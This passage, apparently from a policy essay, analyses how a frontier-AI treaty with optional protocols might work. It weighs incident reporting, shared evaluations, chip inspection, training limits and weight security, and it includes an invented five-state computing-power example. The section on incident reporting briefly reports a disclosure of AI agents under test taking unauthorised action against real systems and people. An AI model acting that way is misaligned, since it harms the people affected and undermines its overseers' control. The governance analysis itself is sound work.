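Optional protocols could let governments that agree on reporting accidents start there, without waiting until they agree on halting research. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the most urgent protocols to come first for this reason. Past framework treaties have sometimes produced protocols quickly, but often they have not. By the dates Villalobos and Maas give, the Montreal Protocol took effect four months after the ozone convention it belongs to. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and two protocols to the biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. Villalobos and Maas also report the legal scholar Matz-Lück's argument that states turn to framework treaties when they are deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be slow too.

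Letting states choose protocols might also keep rivals in one forum. Villalobos and Maas describe how two competing treaties could emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules light enough to preserve their lead, and China might then bring together countries that felt excluded, with more emphasis on sharing benefits. Within a single framework, each side could accept the protocols it preferred and still discuss the others. This is probably the best argument for the Convention's model, which has kept all five permanent members of the Security Council in the same meetings even when relations between them were very bad. But a forum that works by consensus also gives each rival a veto, and Russia used its veto in November 2026 to weaken the plan for talks on autonomous weapons.

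Optional protocols would also allow governments to add rules as AI changes. Governments do not know what future systems will be able to do, and because treaties are hard to amend, a detailed treaty might lock in the wrong rules for decades. However, the option to add protocols does not ensure that governments will use it. They have adopted no new protocol to the Convention since 2003.

Villalobos and Maas warn that governments allowed to choose their protocols may treat a treaty's minimum as all they need to do. They cite research that partly attributes slow cuts in emissions to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. A frontier AI treaty could have the same effect if joining it let governments say they had dealt with the problem. Some damage from AI might also be irreversible, in which case a protocol adopted ten years later would not help.

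How serious these dangers are depends on what a protocol requires. A state that refuses to share accident reports does much less harm to the other parties than one that refuses to limit training.

### What happens when a state declines

The table sorts five possible protocols by the effect of a refusal.

| Protocol | Effect if some states decline |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Members still learn from one another |
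| Shared evaluations | Members still get better tests |
| Mutual inspection | Little value unless rivals both accept |
| Limits on training | One capable outsider can defeat the purpose |
| Security of model weights | One badly guarded copy can defeat the purpose |

#### Reporting and evaluations

Under an incident-reporting protocol, governments would tell each other when an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent example, the UK AI Security Institute's disclosure in July 2026 of nineteen events in which AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Another government can use such a report to check its own tests, whether or not China or the United States has joined the protocol.

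One objection is that the countries whose reports would be most useful are also the most likely to decline the protocol. Schwab and colleagues find that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, so if only other states joined, they might have little to report. The protocol would be less valuable but still useful, because people use the same models everywhere and accidents can happen wherever they do. Governments may also fear that their reports will reveal weaknesses to rivals who share nothing in return. A protocol could reduce this risk by limiting sensitive details to members.

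Agreeing on common definitions may be a bigger practical difficulty. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison showing that California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act use different categories of harm. A small group of willing states could settle on definitions that others adopt later, which is a good reason not to wait for everyone.

Shared evaluations, or common tests for dangerous abilities, belong in the same group. Scholefield and colleagues report that the science is immature and that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter the results. States that pool their methods would improve their tests even if others stayed out. This grouping is less certain if the protocol also requires a model to pass the tests before release, because developers might then move to a country that had declined the protocol, which would begin to resemble a limit on development.

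#### Inspection

Mutual inspection would let foreign inspectors check how a country uses its AI chips, mainly to reassure governments that suspect each other. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If only one of them accepted inspection, it would risk exposing trade and military secrets without learning anything about the other. Inspections between countries that don't suspect each other, such as Canada and Norway, would not reassure the governments that are worried.

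Inspections among friendly states could still be useful practice. Inspectors would learn how to check a data centre without copying secrets from it, and rivals could later adopt a method that had already worked. A government might also open its facilities first to show good faith. These are reasons to start trials early, but the main purpose of such a protocol is to allow inspections between states that do not trust each other, and it cannot do that until rivals join.

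#### Limits on training and security of weights

If the danger is a system that could harm people everywhere, limits on training depend most on who stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain others, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

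A treaty that restrained only some developers might still reduce risk. Suppose five developers each ran an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk would be about 9.6 per cent, and a treaty that stopped four of them would reduce it to 2 per cent. But the risks are unlikely to stay the same. The developer left outside might be the least careful of the five, and the restrained states would have a strong reason to leave the treaty once that developer overtook theirs. A partial limit may still be useful for a short time, because even a six-month delay could be valuable if researchers used it well.

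Where to place a limit also depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A government worried mainly about job losses or fraud at home might benefit from limiting its own companies even if other governments didn't limit theirs. The argument about outsiders applies most strongly to loss of control over AI and to weapons that cross borders.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A state that protects its own companies' weights benefits even if other states leave theirs unprotected, because its rivals can no longer steal those weights. That benefit disappears if someone steals an equally capable model from a developer elsewhere. The protocol's effect therefore depends on whether every state with such a model has joined. A state with no advanced models can decline without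 much effect, unless foreign companies keep copies in its data centres.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and a security protocol would have to specify whether this is allowed. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took more computation to train than the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Anyone can download them, so no treaty could now recall every copy.

### Five states with unequal computing power

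An invented example shows why a count of members can mislead. Five states have all the world's frontier computing power. State P has 45 per cent, Q 35, R 12, S 5 and T 3. They may accept each protocol separately, and they choose as follows.

| Protocol | Parties | Share of states | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | P, R, S, T | 80% | 65% |
| Mutual inspection | R, S, T | 60% | 20% |
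| Security of model weights | P, Q, R | 60% | 92% |
| Limits on training | Q, R, S, T | 80% | 55% |

Incident reporting and the training limit have the same number of parties, but reporting is more successful and works reasonably well without Q. The training limit leaves out P, the largest developer, so Q would be giving up its chance to compete while P carried on. Q would probably leave before long, and the limit would then cover only a fifth of the computing power.

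Most of the states have accepted the inspection protocol, but it does not cover P and Q, the two rivals whose suspicions matter most. The protocol on security of weights has fewer parties than the one on reporting but covers far more computing power. Even so, a single copy of an advanced model in S or T could undo much of its benefit.

The share of computing power is a better measure than the share of states, but it can also mislead. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10 per cent of the five states' combined computing power for a year, and that only P, Q and R could each do it alone. A training limit that bound those three would then cover every state able to break it.

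That would soon change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, as developers find better methods. If the states' computing power stays the same, the share of it needed to train the dangerous model falls at the same rate.

| Time | Share of computing power needed | States able to train the model |
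|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | P, Q, R |
| After one year | 3.3% | P, Q, R, S |
| After two years | 1.1% | All five |

After two years, even a limit that covered 97 per cent of the computing power would fail if T stayed out. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If research continued at the same pace, more and more states would have to accept the limit for it to work.

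A treaty would also need a rule for assigning computing power to states. If a company from P rents a data centre in T, the chips could count toward either state's share. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would make each state responsible for everything in its "sphere of effective control", which might make both P and T responsible for the same chips. For a training limit, counting the chips twice is safer than missing them.

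### How far weapons law is a guide

Most of the Convention's rules place little burden on a party in peacetime, but a limit on AI training would reduce sales, slow research and perhaps slow economic growth from the day it took effect. Wide acceptance of the rules on incendiary weapons is therefore weak evidence that many states would accept limits on AI development.

A limit on AI training cannot be applied reciprocally the way a weapons protocol can. An army can observe a protocol toward one enemy and not another, but a company cannot train a model that is dangerous to only one country, so a training limit protects either nearly everyone or nobody.

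Breaches of the Convention are easier to see than breaches of a limit on AI training would be. A burned town is visible from outside, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The Convention has operated with very little inspection, but a training limit would probably need more.

Governments command the armies that the Convention restricts. Most AI developers are private companies, so a state that accepted a protocol would also have to pass and enforce laws at home. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and found that none outside the EU legally requires any developer to evaluate its models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law.

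The most important difference may be that so few states host frontier developers. Each new party adds a little to a treaty on weapons that many armies own, but the success of a frontier AI treaty might depend on the second party joining, while the hundredth might add almost nothing. This could make agreement easier, since two governments could settle the main terms. The draft by Scher and colleagues reflects this by giving the United States and China the first seats on the council that would govern the agreement.

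Other countries still matter because some make chips or the machines that produce them, and others host data centres or could become developers as training gets cheaper. They would also suffer from a disaster caused by decisions they had no say in, which is why Cass-Beggs and colleagues want representative global institutions.

Finally, customary law would fill fewer gaps for AI than it does for weapons. Villalobos and Maas think general duties, such as the duty not to cause harm across borders, could apply to AI. But customary law does not limit the size of training runs, so a state that declined a protocol containing such a limit would be almost entirely free of it.

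### Design choices

A compulsory core would stop states from joining without accepting the most important duties. But a state whose refusal would ruin a training limit can also refuse the whole treaty. If the United States had to accept the limit to become a party, it might stay out, and the other parties would lose its incident reports as well. An early treaty would do better with a modest core, such as duties to report serious incidents and disclose the locations of large groups of AI chips. Both duties would be useful immediately, and disclosing chip locations would make a later limit easier to check. Villalobos and Maas want a more demanding core with immediate verification, which would be better if the main developers' governments agreed to it.

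Requiring states to choose from a named list would help less. Lists suit treaties whose parts can roughly replace one another, as the branches of social security can in the International Labour Organization's convention. Nothing can replace a training limit. If the list offered alternatives to the limit, a state could avoid it by choosing one of them. If the list offered none, the limit would be part of a compulsory core.

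Linked protocols look more promising. The treaty could require a state that accepts limits on training to accept inspection too, and treat withdrawal from one as withdrawal from both. Without inspection, rivals would have to trust each other to keep to the limits, which they are unlikely to do. Negotiators could also link safety rules to benefits, so that a government wanting access to advanced AI had to accept security duties. But each link adds a possible reason for states to refuse, so it makes sense to link only protocols that would fail without each other.

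#### When a protocol should take effect

A threshold like the Convention's, which any twenty states can meet, would suit a protocol on incident reporting, though a lower number might be better. A protocol limiting training could instead enter into force only after named states had accepted it, so that none of them would be bound before its rivals. But the same kind of rule has kept the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests from entering into force for thirty years, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several still have not ratified.

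A required share of computing power would be more flexible, because the list of essential states could change without an amendment. If the required share is *t*, any state with more than 1 − *t* of the computing power could still prevent the protocol from taking effect. In the example, a 90 per cent requirement gives P, Q and R this veto. An 80 per cent requirement gives it only to P and Q, but the limit could then take effect without R, which can already train the dangerous model.

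These vetoes would do little additional harm to a training limit, which would not work without those states anyway. A better condition would combine the share with a requirement that every state able to carry out a dangerous training run join before the limit takes effect. The parties would need to reassess regularly which states have that ability, because the requirements are falling, as the table shows.

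#### Rewards and defaults

Benefits can give reluctant states a reason to join. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets or AI technology depend on following the rules, partly on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The benefits should depend on accepting a particular protocol rather than on membership alone, because a government could become a member by accepting only the two easiest protocols.

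Under this approach, countries that import AI chips could lose a great deal by staying out, but the countries whose acceptance matters most design or make their own and would lose much less. Withholding chips from poorer countries would also conflict with the aim of sharing AI's benefits, unless joining was easy for them. A fair arrangement might require little of them, since a country with no large data centres would at first have hardly anything to limit or inspect.

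Given Galbraith's findings, it would also be worth binding every party to incident reporting unless it opts out, because reporting is more useful when more states take part. An opt-out rule would do little for a training limit, because the United States and China would consider the limit carefully whatever the default.

#### Adopting and changing the rules

Adopting protocols by majority vote would prevent one government from blocking a protocol that it was free to decline. The case for majority voting is strong for incident reporting and shared evaluations, since willing states can benefit from them without the others. But a limit on training would not work if the United States or China were outvoted and stayed out, so in practice it needs the agreement of the main developers' governments, whatever the voting rule. The treaty could therefore use majority voting for most protocols and require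 the agreement of specified states for limits on training.

Changes to a limit need yet another rule. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would trigger regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers they cite want such limits revised as often as every couple of months. If each revision bound only the states that accepted it, as under the 1980 Convention, the parties could be following several limits within a year, and developers would have a reason to move to the state with the loosest one.

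Revisions to a training limit would therefore have to bind all parties automatically. Governments might find that hard to accept unless they could leave quickly. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The Convention's year of notice might be long enough for the outsider to overtake them. But with a short notice period, a member that had prepared in secret could leave and start training before the others could react. Short notice would therefore be safe only if inspections continued until the day of departure.
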